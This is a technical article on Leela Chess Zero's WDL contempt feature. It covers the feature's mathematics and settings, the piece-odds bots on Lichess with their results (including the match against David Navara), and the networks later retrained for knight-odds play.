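Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes WDL contempt as an Elo-based transformation of the network's win, draw and loss probabilities. It was in development by early February 2023, when a user in the TalkChess thread *Cheese* (2023) pointed others to a test build of the code, pull request 1791. It was released in v0.30.0 that July.

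The method replaces the three probabilities with two other numbers. Imagine that the result of the game depends on a random quantity x. The side to be assessed wins if x comes out above +1, loses if it comes out below −1, and draws in between. The quantity follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with a mean μ and a spread s. The network's W and L determine both:

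$$a = \ln\left(\frac{1}{L} - 1\right) \qquad b = \ln\left(\frac{1}{W} - 1\right)$$

$$\mu = \frac{a - b}{a + b} \qquad s = \frac{2}{a + b}$$

The mean μ measures which side stands better. When μ is 1, half the curve lies above the winning line, so W is 50 per cent. Lc0 now displays μ as its evaluation, under the name WDL_mu, which makes its numbers comparable with Stockfish's. Naphthalin notes that +1.00 is also about what White gains if Black starts without an edge pawn.

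The spread s measures how unsettled the game is. In the equation's other form, which a reply to Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, makes easy to see, it depends on the single ratio D/(W·L):

$$s = \frac{2}{\ln\left(1 + \dfrac{D}{W L}\right)}$$

The ratio is large and s is small when a draw is almost certain, and s is larger when both sides have real chances to win. The project had been looking for such a measure for some months. On 20 March 2023 it tweeted the formula for s and said it was trying to detect sharpness inside the engine. The Lichess forum post *WDL and centipawn transition everywhere notes* includes a copy of the tweet.

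Ajedrecista recognised the formula from the older rating model used by the program BayesElo. That model describes players' results with one parameter for the difference in strength and another, drawelo, for how readily their games end in draws. In Lc0's formula, μ is the strength difference divided by drawelo, and s is about 174 divided by drawelo. Lc0 thus applies to a single position the kind of calculation that rating programs apply to a set of games.

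Contempt then moves the mean by an amount that depends on the spread, and a second factor adjusts the spread for the players' accuracy:

$$\mu' = \mu + s^2 \Delta \qquad s' = r\,s$$

Here Δ grows with the rating gap, and r is above 1 when the players are less accurate than the network's self-play and below 1 when they are more accurate. The last step turns the new mean and spread back into probabilities:

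$$W' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1 - \mu')/s'}} \qquad L' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1 + \mu')/s'}} \qquad D' = 1 - W' - L'$$

The search computes Q from W′ and L′ and otherwise proceeds as usual.

The square in the first equation distinguishes WDL contempt from a fixed bonus for the better player. One way to understand it is to think of the rest of the game as a long series of small errors by both sides. The variance of the result, which is proportional to s², grows in proportion to the number of errors still to come, and so does the advantage of the side that errs less. A rating gap therefore matters a great deal in a position with many chances to go wrong, and hardly at all in a dead draw.

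*Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, by ChessEngineLab, calculates s² for a range of positions with a formula from an Lc0 developer. In one level position s² was 0.31, and it fell to 0.16 when the queens and rooks were removed. Two other positions both had a Stockfish evaluation of about −0.5. In one, from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White had given up a piece and three pawns to hold back Black's development, and s² was 1.8. In the other it was 0.14, so the same rating gap would move the mean about thirteen times as far in the Caruana game. Because trades can lower s², as in the level position, the setting can discourage them without the hand-written rule that Dragon needed.

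### Two positions with the same score

Suppose an odds giver has a 5 per cent chance of winning, 25 of drawing and 70 of losing in one position, and chances of 0.5, 34 and 65.5 per cent in another. Both positions have an expected score of 0.175, so the standard search rates them equally. The table shows the effect of contempt with Δ = 1 and the spread left unscaled (r = 1).

| | Unsettled position | Settled position |
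|---|---|---|
| W / D / L | 0.050 / 0.250 / 0.700 | 0.005 / 0.340 / 0.655 |
| Expected score | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| a, b | −0.85, 2.94 | −0.64, 5.29 |
| μ | −1.81 | −1.28 |
| s | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| μ′ = μ + s² | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| New W / D / L | 0.120 / 0.406 / 0.473 | 0.008 / 0.440 / 0.553 |
| New expected score | 0.323 | 0.228 |

Before contempt is applied, the unsettled position is half a point worse than the settled one, measured by μ. Contempt makes it the better of the two and nearly doubles its expected score. Most of the improvement comes from losses becoming draws, since the chance of losing falls by 23 percentage points while the chance of winning rises by 7.

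In a balanced position where the network expects a draw 58 per cent of the time, μ is 0 and s is 0.75. Setting Δ = 1 shifts μ by s², which raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.625, equivalent to a rating gap of about 90 points under the Elo formula. By the same method, a gap of 250 points corresponds to Δ = 2.6, and the two positions in the table then have expected scores of 0.61 and 0.32. These conversions are only a guide to scale. Lc0 has its own Elo model, which also takes the players' level into account, and Naphthalin refers readers to the pull request for the details.

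The factor r matters at piece odds even without a rating gap. If a balanced position ends in a draw 58 per cent of the time between engines and 40 per cent between people, the spread must grow from 0.75 to 1.18, a factor of 1.56. With Δ = 0, that factor alone raises the unsettled position from 0.175 to 0.25 and the settled one to 0.22. Inaccuracy on both sides helps whoever is losing because it gives the result more chances to change.

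The formula can overrate lost positions when the network also gives them little chance of a draw, because D/(W·L) is then small and s becomes very large. With a 1 per cent chance of winning, 1 of drawing and 98 of losing, s is 2.84. At Δ = 1 this position's expected score rises from 0.015 to 0.20, and at Δ = 1.5 it reaches 0.51, far above the settled position's 0.26. An engine using these scores would favour lost positions with few drawing chances. Lc0 therefore caps s, and v0.31 made the cap adjustable. The cap matters most at piece odds, where such estimates are common. The project's later knight-odds bot set it at 2.5, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

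### The settings

Six settings control the feature. Their defaults come from Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, except for the attenuation default, which comes from a guide to the feature by the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler.

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | the rating advantage reported by the chess interface, if any | Sets the simulated Elo gap between the two sides |
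| WDLCalibrationElo | 0, which keeps the network's own estimates | Gives the rating of the side that Lc0 is playing or analysing for |
| WDLDrawRateReference | 0.50 | Records how often this network expects a draw |
| WDLContemptAttenuation | 1.0 | Multiplies the effect of the rating gap |
| WDLEvalObjectivity | 1.0 | Decides whether the displayed score includes contempt |
| ContemptMode | play | Determines which side counts as the stronger one |

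With WDLCalibrationElo set to 2300, Lc0 estimates how a game between players of about that level would end, but its search still finds tactics far beyond them. The setting does not weaken the engine's play to the chosen rating, as similar settings in many engines do. It affects r and also determines how strongly contempt acts, since the same Elo gap has less effect between very strong players, whose games have a smaller spread. *Engine parameters* calls for a rating adjusted to rapid chess, and the project's rule of thumb is to add about 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. Sadler confirmed to a reader that the rating should be on the FIDE scale, not the Lichess one.

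*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a Lichess blog post, applies the two rating settings to one game. Setting the calibration to 2800 kept the overall shape of the graph but lowered the draw rate, as one would expect given that even elite grandmasters err more than Lc0. Adding a contempt of 100 from Black's side simulated a 2800 player with Black against a 2700 player with White, and raised Black's winning chances throughout.

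WDLDrawRateReference corrects for differences in how often networks from different training runs expect chess to be drawn. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt*, a post of March 2024, lists values from 0.43 for the run called T74 to 0.65 for recent networks from T80. For a balanced position with draw rate d, the equations above reduce to s = 1/ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)), which gives 1.09 at d = 0.43 and 0.64 at d = 0.65. The square of s is almost three times as large at the lower draw rate, so without a correction the same rating gap would have nearly three times the effect. Version 0.30 had a bug that made contempt too weak for networks with high draw rates, and v0.31 fixed it. The user finds the right value by running the network on the starting position with default settings and reading off its draw probability. Sadler had entered 0.58 for a network whose best value was 0.63,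 and the developer responsible for the feature did not think the error made a great difference.

WDLEvalObjectivity affects only the evaluation Lc0 displays. When it is set to 0, Lc0 shows the adjusted estimates that its search uses. When it is set to 1, the display is meant to show an objective evaluation of the chosen move. A user can therefore use contempt to choose an opening move and still see how bad that move would be against a perfect opponent.

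WDLContemptAttenuation changes the moves the engine plays. Naphthalin suggested 0.5 for opening preparation, as a compromise between realistic and objective assessment, and warned that higher values gradually lead to overplay. Leela Chess Zero used 0.6 in one season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), with a calibration of 3600, but its published settings for the final, against an opponent of similar strength, set Contempt to 0.

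ContemptMode has four values. In matches, "play" detects which side Lc0 has. For analysis, the user must name the stronger side with "white_side_analysis" or "black_side_analysis", because there is no opponent. The "disable" value turns contempt off. A negative Contempt simulates a stronger opponent, and Sadler uses this to find solid lines against a much better player.

For knight odds, Naphthalin recommended a calibration of 2700, a contempt of 250 and an objectivity of 0. These values gave reasonable play, but they do not correspond to any real pairing of a superhuman engine with a club player. The knight-odds bot later ran with a calibration of 3300 and a contempt of 450.

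### Ratings on the wrong scale

The first release converted ratings into spreads with a model fitted to engine chess. Top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that their matches begin from openings in which one side is nearly winning, and each pair plays every opening twice, once from each side. The developers call ratings from such matches UHO Elo, and below about 2800 these diverge sharply from ordinary ratings. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player in v0.30, the user had to enter 2750 and 2550. Entering the real ratings doubled the gap and made both players too inaccurate, and both errors strengthened contempt. Ratings below 2200 gave unreasonable results.

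Version 0.31 replaced the model with one that accepts ordinary ratings down to 1500. The old model could produce bizarre play. When a reader of Sadler's blog lowered the calibration from 2700 to 2200 or 1800, Leela moved its king to the third rank between moves 5 and 8. Sadler attributed this to the problem with low ratings that the new version was due to fix.

Sadler's experiments came out roughly right, partly by luck. He had asked for a 2700 player with White against a 2300 player, with an attenuation of 0.5. The attenuation halved the intended gap, but the faulty scale doubled it back. The project estimated that the result was equivalent to 2300 against 1950 under the corrected model. That gap of 350 points was close to the 400 he wanted, but it counted for more at the lower level, and the project thought the total contempt was probably quite a bit higher than he had intended. Sadler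 was still pleased with the ideas the experiments produced.

Sadler's purpose was opening preparation. A professional who must beat a weaker opponent wants an opening that is playable and hard to handle, even if an engine would not rank it best. Among Leela's suggestions was 5.g4 in the Semi-Slav Defence, which pushes a pawn in front of White's own king on the fifth move of a well-known line. Sadler reported that ordinary engines such as Stockfish and Komodo do not follow through on such ideas, and instead try to escape to a worse but holdable endgame. So he had Leela play the positions out against him with the same contempt settings, and found it a useful sparring partner. He added a caveat that also bears on odds play: the setting assumes that the weaker the opponent, the more wildly one should play, but whether that is right depends on the strengths of the two players.

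The result also depended on the network. One reader copied Sadler's settings and let the analysis run for 25 minutes, but 5.g4 stayed at 44.2 per cent, behind three normal moves at 52. The move came up after he installed the network Sadler had used.

### Why the unchanged policy needs many nodes

Contempt changes the evaluation of every position from the first visit, but the policy still decides which positions get a visit. Naphthalin's post cautions that the implementation "doesn't affect the policy" and advises searching at least 10,000 nodes. The later post repeats this advice so that the chosen lines are not just the policy's usual main lines. Sadler wrote, less precisely, that contempt does not change Leela's evaluation but develops as the search goes deeper.

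Contempt cannot affect a move until the search first visits it, and the PUCT rule determines when that happens. Suppose the policy gives a normal move 0.60 and an awkward trap 0.01, and contempt would rate the trap higher. The default $c_{puct}$ is now 1.75, and Lc0 assumes an unvisited move is worth 0.33 less than its parent position. With these values, the trap gets its first visit after about 470 nodes. If the policy gives the trap 0.001, the first visit comes after about 37,000 nodes, though Lc0 slowly raises $c_{puct}$ as the tree grows, which shortens this wait considerably.

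Lc0 will play the trap only once it has collected more visits than the normal move. If its average value is higher by g, and the two moves share nearly all the visits, they draw level when

$$N \approx \left(\frac{2\,c_{puct}\,(P_1 - P_2)}{g}\right)^2$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the policies of the normal move and the trap. For g = 0.05 that is about 1,700 nodes, and for g = 0.02 about 10,700. The growth of $c_{puct}$ makes this stage longer. So at the recommended number of nodes, contempt can overrule the policy when it sees a clear advantage, and has trouble when the advantage is slight or the move is one that the policy all but excludes. At a few hundred nodes Lc0 mostly plays what its original training prefers, whatever the contempt setting.

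Users can also widen the search by raising $c_{puct}$, or by raising PolicyTemperature, which evens out the policy's probabilities. Either change would make the search first visit the trap sooner, but it would do the same for every bad move, leaving fewer nodes to search any line deeply. If the plan behind the trap takes several unusual moves, the delay also recurs at each of the engine's later moves in the tree.

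Searching more nodes has its own drawback, because inside the tree the opponent still replies as Leela would. WDL contempt accounts for a weaker player's errors only after the point where the search stops. In the earlier example of the trap, the search finds the refutation, and contempt then adjusts the value of the resulting position, which is nearly lost anyway. The calculation leaves out the chance that this person would have missed the refutation. Contempt can favor a position full of possible mistakes, but it doesn't account for people's tendency to answer a particular move wrongly.

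The contempt setting also cannot correct a wrong estimate, since it only converts the W, D and L that the network supplies. The developers' first tests at piece odds may show this limit. Lc0 played reasonably without a knight, and even without a rook and a knight, but poorly without a bishop that normally starts the game shut in behind its own pawns. The size of the handicap does not explain the difference, because a bishop is worth no more than a knight, and the kind of contempt was the same in each case. The network may have misjudged the positions without the bishop because they were unfamiliar. Naphthalin announced that the project would put a bot for odds games on Lichess, where people could play against Lc0 with this setting.

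## The first odds bots, with unchanged networks

The Lichess bot that Naphthalin had promised went online as LeelaKnightOdds on 9 November 2023. Anybody could challenge it, even without an account. Leela played White, and the human chose which knight Leela would start without and set a clock of 1 to 15 minutes plus 1 to 10 seconds a move. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman recalls Naphthalin suggesting that contempt would make Leela much better at giving odds. For the first year, the project used only Lc0 with an ordinary network and contempt switched on.

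### Hardware and settings

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, the bot searched about 25,000 nodes per second on Nvidia's laptop RTX 4090 graphics card, so it could reach the 10,000 nodes that Naphthalin advised for contempt even in very fast games. Its network came from T81, one of the project's ordinary training runs. The contempt settings emulated a player rated 3300 (Leela) against one rated 2800 (the human). The team was mainly looking for opponents rated above 2400, thought the bot would perform at around 2600 in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move, and did not expect to change the settings much.

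The team changed the values repeatedly over the next five months. *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* (Kaufman, 2023) gives the December values, and *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) gives provisional ones for a match the following March.

| | November 2023 | December 2023 | Early 2024 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | T81 | 816730 | 816730 | BT4 |
| WDLCalibrationElo | 3300 | 3700 | 3300 | 3200 |
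| Contempt | 500 | 1000 | 450 | 200 |
| Implied rating of the opponent | 2800 | 2700 | 2850 | 3000 |
| Opening variety | random choice over six moves | random choice over five moves, plus a book | less random choice over four moves | short book |

The contempt values in the table are not directly comparable. According to Leela Chess Zero, their effect also depends on the calibration rating, so the 1000 used in December was less than twice as strong as the 500 used in November. The March bot may have needed a smaller value because it ran a pre-release version of v0.31, which fixed the bug in contempt. In all four versions, the imagined opponent was far stronger than the people who played the bot. The developers chose the ratings to get better results, not to describe the two players.

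The bot's first problem was its openings. It chose its early moves partly at random to avoid repeating the same game, and Kaufman (2023), in *LeelaKnightOdds*, reported that it did worse whenever this produced a bad line. A weak opening is especially damaging to a side that is already a knight down. On the night of 19 November the team added a book of prepared three-move openings. The next day the bot won its first fifteen games, including three at 15'+10" against a player with a blitz rating of 2545, before Kaufman held it to a draw at 5'+3".

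Kaufman also noticed that conventional engines at knight odds play "correct" chess, picking up a pawn here and there and trying to hold a draw, while Leela with contempt played for mate. This is roughly what we would expect if the wrong aim had been holding the older engines back. The new aim worked less well against opponents who did not make human mistakes. Most of the bot's early losses were to people running Stockfish at full strength, some of whom deliberately gave the extra piece back in the opening. Kaufman called it ridiculous to pit Leela against full-strength Stockfish at knight odds, and added that with so much contempt Leela could not be expected to hold its own even from a roughly level position.

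### Results after 1,800 games

By early February 2024, LeelaKnightOdds had played more than 1,800 games. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates its strength from roughly 520 of those games, played against strong human players at three speeds.

| Speed | Games | Performance on Lichess | FIDE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, 5'+5" and slower | about 200 | about 2800 | 2630 |
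| Blitz, 3'+2" to 5'+3" | about 140 | about 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet, 1'+1" | about 180 | above 3400 | none given |

In bullet the bot won 178 games, drew two and lost none against players with an average rating of 2560. By the Elo formula, a score of 179 out of 180 corresponds to a rating about 900 points above theirs. Two more draws would have lowered that estimate by about 120 points, which is why the developers said only that the result was off the human scale.

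They were cautious about the other two estimates as well, because some games ended when a player ran out of time and some opponents' ratings were inaccurate. Few of the opponents had FIDE ratings above 2500, so it was unclear whether the estimates held against stronger players. Kaufman's December report includes a 13–2 win at 8'+3" over an anonymous grandmaster with a Lichess blitz rating of 2677, and 110 straight wins over a player rated 2008. It also lacks evidence against stronger players, because apart from bullet the bot had not yet faced anyone rated above 2700.

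The Leela bot looks like a clear advance on Komodo Dragon. Kaufman recalled that grandmaster Alex Lenderman had played many fast knight-odds games against Dragon and broken even at about 5'+2". He guessed that Lenderman would have a Lichess blitz rating of 2700 to 2800, which would put Leela 200 to 300 points ahead of Dragon at similar speeds. This comparison involves several guesses. Leela achieved its results with a network trained only on ordinary chess.

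### Why the clock favours the odds receiver

The faster the game, the better the bot performed, as the developers had expected. Extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. The odds receiver starts with a winning position and mostly needs to avoid serious mistakes, which a few more minutes will often prevent. An engine searching 25,000 nodes a second makes few such mistakes, and Kaufman's simulations with Dragon had already suggested that it gains nothing from more time at knight odds. In the earlier example, the trap is worth 0.42 to the odds giver if the human finds the refutation 40 per cent of the time, but only 0.22 if a slower clock raises that to 70 per cent.

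Anyone good enough to beat the bot in a long game has what the developers call a "fair time control", a faster speed at which the chances are even. They thought this was probably somewhere in blitz for strong grandmasters. They could measure the bot against a top player by starting at a plausible speed and adjusting the clock until the games became close.

### Bots for larger handicaps

Most Lichess players had no chance against LeelaKnightOdds at any speed. Around the time of the 1,800-game report, the project added two easier bots. LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen, and LeelaQueenForKnight starts without its queen against a human who starts without the queen's knight. LeelaRookOdds followed on 29 February. LeelaKnightOdds also began to accept games as Black, which gives the human the first move as well as the extra knight.

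The expected ratings for rapid games on Lichess were 2650 for the rook bot with White and 2500 with Black, about 2250 for queen-for-knight odds, and about 1800 for queen odds. In *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, Kaufman (2024) calculated a performance rating of 2645 for the rook bot at 5'+3" in its first month. He said this was close to an average grandmaster's usual blitz rating, and suggested that even a rook-odds match against a grandmaster rated 2500 FIDE might be fair at this speed.

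### The match with David Navara

The first public test against a top player came on 30 March 2024, against David Navara, the leading Czech grandmaster, who had FIDE ratings of 2701 in rapid and 2688 in blitz. Kaufman called him the strongest player ever to take knight odds from a computer in a public match. Navara was also unusually well prepared for strange positions because he had long experience of chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Leela had White in all ten games, alternating between starting without its b1 knight and without its g1 knight. The match began with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move, and the clock was to be adjusted according to the score. The bot ran on four desktop RTX 4090 cards, with a limit on its nodes per move so that it would play a little faster if the games became longer.

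Kaufman confirmed that the network was the standard BT4, with no training for odds. In the days before the match, the bot had played 24 games at 5'+3" against people with blitz ratings above 2500, winning 19, drawing three and losing two. Its performance rating was 2956, compared with Navara's Lichess blitz rating of 2876. Kaufman considered Navara the underdog at the match's first time control and guessed that the two sides would be evenly matched at 10'+2". He added that Navara would be trying harder than people who played the bot for fun.

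Navara won 7–3, with six wins, two draws and two losses, and the time control got shorter during the match, the opposite of what Kaufman had predicted. Sadler (2024), who commentated on the match, reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara won the first two games easily and cut the time to 3'+2" to give Leela better chances. He won the third game, lost the fourth, won the fifth and drew the sixth. He shortened the time to 3'+1" for the seventh and lost, then drew the eighth and won the last two.

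By the Elo formula, three points out of ten against a player rated 2688 is a performance of about 2540. In the eight faster games alone, Leela's three points are worth about 2600. The project's estimate for blitz had been 2700. Ten games are too few to refute that figure, but the direction of the error is easy to explain. Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand, because his database software couldn't handle the unusual starting position properly. From them he worked out a solid way of developing his pieces, which he used in every game, and five rules for himself:

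1. Keep the king safe.
2. Exchange queens when possible.
3. Keep the position simple and quiet.
4. Don't create technical weaknesses.
5. Watch the clock.

These rules work against WDL contempt, which steers Leela towards unsettled positions, where s² is high. If Black insists on trades and a closed structure, every position Leela can reach has a low s², so contempt has little effect on its choice of move. Sadler described Navara's early openings as leaving Leela no chance to create an imbalance, and the tactics that did arise were too small to matter.

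Leela scored mostly when Navara ran short of time. In the fourth game he failed for the first time to reach an open or stable position. He objectively kept his advantage, but with little time left he could not deal with a breakthrough in the centre, and his king ended up trapped on the back rank. In the sixth Leela reached an ending with only its king and pawns against a king, knight and pawns, but drew with a stalemate trick. Navara lost the seventh on time, although Leela was clearly better by then. In the eighth he left a bishop hanging, perhaps his only real blunder of the match, but still drew with a rook and knight against a queen. In the tenth he gave Leela no counterplay and played faster than the engine.

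Casual opponents had found the same bot much harder to beat. By Sadler's figures for the preceding month, it performed at 2818 over more than 1,100 games without the b1 knight and at 2901 over 245 games without the g1 knight. Dragon had also done better without its g1 knight. In the games Sadler picked out, Leela used its pawns to shut in the opponent's pieces, often giving up one or two pawns in the process. It did not always avoid exchanges, even though it was behind in material. In a blitz game against a player rated 2354, it offered a trade of bishops and later gave Black the option of exchanging a well-placed knight for its other bishop. Black's remaining pieces were passive, and Leela's pawns kept them that way. Against Navara it seldom got that far, because he traded off the right pieces and blocked the pawns before they could advance.

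### Where the unchanged networks failed

At knight odds, contempt was enough to make an ordinary network competitive with grandmasters in blitz. It worked less well at other handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play got worse quickly as the missing pieces increased in number and value.

Missing bishops caused the most trouble. Naphthalin had reported poor results without a bishop in the first tests of 2023, and the later post explains that the network seemed to "hallucinate" the missing bishops "back into existence" and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. A bishop moves only on squares of one colour, so players commonly put their pawns on the other colour and leave the bishop to guard the squares between them. Without the bishop, the same pawn moves leave those squares unguarded. Both sides had started with two bishops in all of the network's training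 games, so it had hardly ever had to judge an opening without one.

That failure fits unfamiliar positions much better than the wrong aim. Weak squares are a liability against any opponent, including a perfect one, so the network was wrong by its own original standard. The size of the handicap does not explain the failure either. Kaufman values a bishop at only half a pawn more than a knight, and in the first tests Lc0 had coped without a rook and a knight together. Contempt could not repair the damage, because the network's estimates were already too favourable before contempt adjusted them. (For a related reason, the project later left single-bishop odds out of its ranked challenges.)

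The decline with larger handicaps is harder to attribute to either explanation, because both predict it. A rook is usually counted as two points more than a knight, and the rook bot with White had an expected rating about 150 points below the knight bot's. Going from rook to queen odds gives up four more points of material, and the expected rating fell by another 850. By Kaufman's rule that a piece matters less between weaker players, each extra point of material should have lowered the rating by less as the opponents got weaker, but it lowered it by more. Some of this may be unavoidable, since the bot has less to attack with when it has no queen.

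The developers found that the best contempt settings for queen odds barely differed from those for knight odds. They concluded that, whatever the handicap, contempt mainly served to get Leela through the opening reasonably and keep it out of forced exchanges. If the main trouble at queen odds were still that Leela expected too much of its opponent, the queen-odds bot should have needed much more contempt, because it was meant for weaker players. Unfamiliarity is therefore the likelier cause of the extra decline, though contempt is a crude model of an opponent, and a better model might have helped where more contempt did not.

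Only some networks could cope with a missing queen, and only from selected positions, so the project offered three specific larger handicaps instead of a free choice. Kaufman mentioned that the bots for larger odds ran smaller networks than BT4. With the same kind of contempt, the result depended on the network, which again suggests that the networks differed in how well they judged strange positions. Speed may also have played a part. A smaller network runs faster, and searching more nodes gives contempt a better chance of overruling a policy that prefers normal moves. In that case, part of the smaller networks' gain came from playing with a different aim.

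While tuning the knight bot, Kaufman ran a side experiment which suggests that unfamiliar positions can weaken a network even when the odds are only a knight. To simulate strong human opponents, he used Komodo Dragon limited to a rating of 2700, either with its small neural network or with the older evaluation without one. The two versions were about equally strong in normal chess, but the version without the network was much stronger when receiving knight odds. Kaufman's explanation was that the network hardly helped in abnormal positions, while the version that used it searched much less. The result applies only loosely to Leela, because Dragon's network is a different kind and was playing the side with the extra piece.

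The experiment also points to a difficulty in improving the bots further. Before the Navara match, Uri Blass objected that changes are easy to test against engines, but that doing better against engines at knight odds may not mean doing better against people. Kaufman answered that a change that helps against engines normally helps against people too, though not by the same number of rating points. In the same discussion, the programmer Andrew Grant asked whether Leela would have a network trained specially for odds, which he thought should easily give it a small edge. Kaufman agreed that it might, since Dragon had already gained from one. By November 2024, all four bots were using such a network.

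## The network retrained for knight odds

In 2024 a volunteer on the Leela project made the first network specifically for giving odds. Leela Chess Zero credits marcus98, while Kaufman's forum post gives the name as "Marcus87". The volunteer fine-tuned a network that already played well, which means continuing to train it on a smaller set of new games. By late September the network was running on a test account called LeelaKnightOdds-dev.

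### The training games

The fine-tuning used knight-odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero, one player was the bot's earlier configuration with contempt, and the other was an engine imitating strong human play. The team mainly wanted better results and openings at knight odds, but expected the gains to carry over to the other handicaps.

In December 2025, Kaufman described how the team makes its odds networks in general:

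1. Start from an existing strong Leela network.
2. Have a standard Leela network, sometimes with contempt, play 100,000 to 500,000 games against one or more human-like networks.
3. Continue training on those games.
4. Play the result against human-like networks of suitable strength, and put it in the bots only if it does better.

For the human-like side, the team first used networks made by others: Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, named after the ratings they imitate, and Elite 1 and Elite 2. Some members later trained their own. Kaufman ran many of the training games on home computers, and the team rented machines when its own hardware wasn't enough.

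Starting from a strong network keeps the number of training games manageable. Even the largest set used for retraining is only about 1 per cent of the size of AlphaZero's. Kaufman estimated that training from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce stronger networks.

lucario6607, who generated games for several of the later networks, added in the same discussion that the two players should never swap colours. White is always Leela with a piece missing, and Black is always the human-like network. This matters because Lc0 uses one network for both players when it searches. With fixed colours, the network learns odds play for White and human play for Black. If the players alternated colours, the missing piece would still identify them at the start of a game. But an odds giver often wins its material back, and from then on nothing on the board would show which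 player was the human-like one.

One drawback of this method is that the network can't play Black on its own. When the human has White, the project uses a special build of Lc0 whose SwapColors option exchanges the colours whenever the network evaluates a position.

### What the two outputs now mean

After this training, the policy predicts what a strong human would play as Black, mistakes included, and suggests for White the moves that Leela preferred when it was a knight down and playing with contempt. If the fine-tuning used visit shares as its target, as Lc0's training normally does, the awkward moves that a search with contempt could find only after thousands of nodes now get a high probability before any search.

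The WDL estimate changes because the network learns it from the results of games. For a side missing a knight, the standard network's estimate predicts the result of a game between two copies of Leela. The retrained network was trained on hundreds of thousands of games in which the side with the extra knight often went wrong, so its estimate predicts the result against that kind of opponent. In the notation of the first section, its policy on Black's turn estimates p(r | s), the chance of each human reply, and its expected score estimates V_response. This isn't stated outright in any of the project's posts, but it follows from the choice of training games. It also fits the project's statement that the bots no longer need contempt to detect when a position is difficult.

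TalkChess members argued about this aim in December 2024, using a position from a game played by Kaissa, a Soviet program of the 1970s. Kaissa, playing Black, was in check and could either give up a rook or move its king, which allowed a forced mate. White wins either way with perfect play. Kaissa gave up the rook, and Uri Blass found that Komodo Dragon did too, even in its MCTS mode. He believed that the knight-odds bot would move the king, but didn't report testing it. Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, asked what Black would gain by this, since the position is still hopeless if White misses the mate. Kaufman answered that giving up the rook amounts to resigning, while even a grandmaster might overlook the mate, and that a 1 per cent chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001 per cent chance. He said the odds bots handle such choices well because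 they maximise their chance of a win or draw against a human of about the level the handicap implies.

Training against a fixed opponent causes problems when the real opponent is much weaker. On 6 October 2024 a forum regular called Father, rated 2082 on Lichess, drew with LeelaKnightOdds-dev at three minutes per player without increment. He blocked the position with pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares until the game ended after 110 moves. A draw against a strong player is a good result for a side playing without a knight, and the network has no input for the opponent's rating, so it values a draw just as highly against a 2082 player. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman thanked Father for exposing the problem of early draws by repetition and said the team was working on it.

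### Why the search can be shorter

With the unchanged network, contempt needed at least 10,000 nodes because the search had to reach moves that the policy almost ruled out. The retrained policy proposes such moves immediately, and the WDL estimate already allows for human mistakes beyond the end of the search. Leela Chess Zero reports that the bots therefore need fewer nodes to choose reasonable moves, so a single RTX 4090 can run more games at once.

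More search can make the retrained network worse at odds. In the earlier example of the trap and the queen trade, suppose the new network's estimates are all correct, with a 40 per cent chance for the refutation and a value of 0.42 for the trap on the first visit. With Lc0's default settings, nine of the next ten visits below the trap go to the refutation, because that reply is so much better for Black. The trap's average value falls to about 0.11, below the queen trade's 0.15. In real games the fall takes longer, because the refutation is often several moves deep or the network at first overrates the resulting position for White. But with PUCT the simulated human always plays better as the search continues, even if the policy predicts human play perfectly.

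Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, similarly explained that deeper search makes every move look hopeless, so the engine picks the one that would hold out longest against Stockfish. The bot does well against people because it doesn't look much further ahead than they can. Each handicap therefore has a best number of nodes, which the team estimated by playing against engines trained to imitate grandmasters in fast games, using settings that gave both sides fairly even chances. At knight odds, 15,000 nodes tested best, but the team chose 20,000 because it considered too many nodes much safer than too few. This takes roughly a second per move on the team's hardware.

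At knight odds, the retrained bot therefore still searches more nodes than the minimum needed for contempt. The reduction in search is much clearer at queen odds, where a separately trained network used only 800 nodes, too few for contempt to have much effect on the standard network's choices.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, uses a related approach for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Like the odds networks, it learns from games between unequal players. In some of its self-play games, one side searches more than the other, and the network receives the size of that imbalance as an input. When KataGo gives a handicap, it can set this input as if it were searching much more than its opponent, which makes it play more aggressively. This method needs no human games, and one network covers a range of gaps in strength. However, the network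 learns to expect the mistakes of an engine that has searched too little, which may differ from those people make. Leela's odds networks learn from more human-like mistakes, but only at the level of their training opponents.

### What the training details leave open

The announcement and the team's later forum posts leave out most of what someone would need to repeat the fine-tuning, including the loss function, the learning rate, and the name of the standard network that the training started from. The project had not publicly released the new network when it was announced in November 2024.

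They also report no ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient of the training at a time. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of Leela's earlier weakness came from the wrong aim and how much from unfamiliar positions, because the new games introduced a missing knight and a human-like opponent together. Training on knight-odds games between two equally strong copies of Leela would have shown how much familiarity alone helped, and training on ordinary games against a human-like network would have shown how much the new opponent helped.

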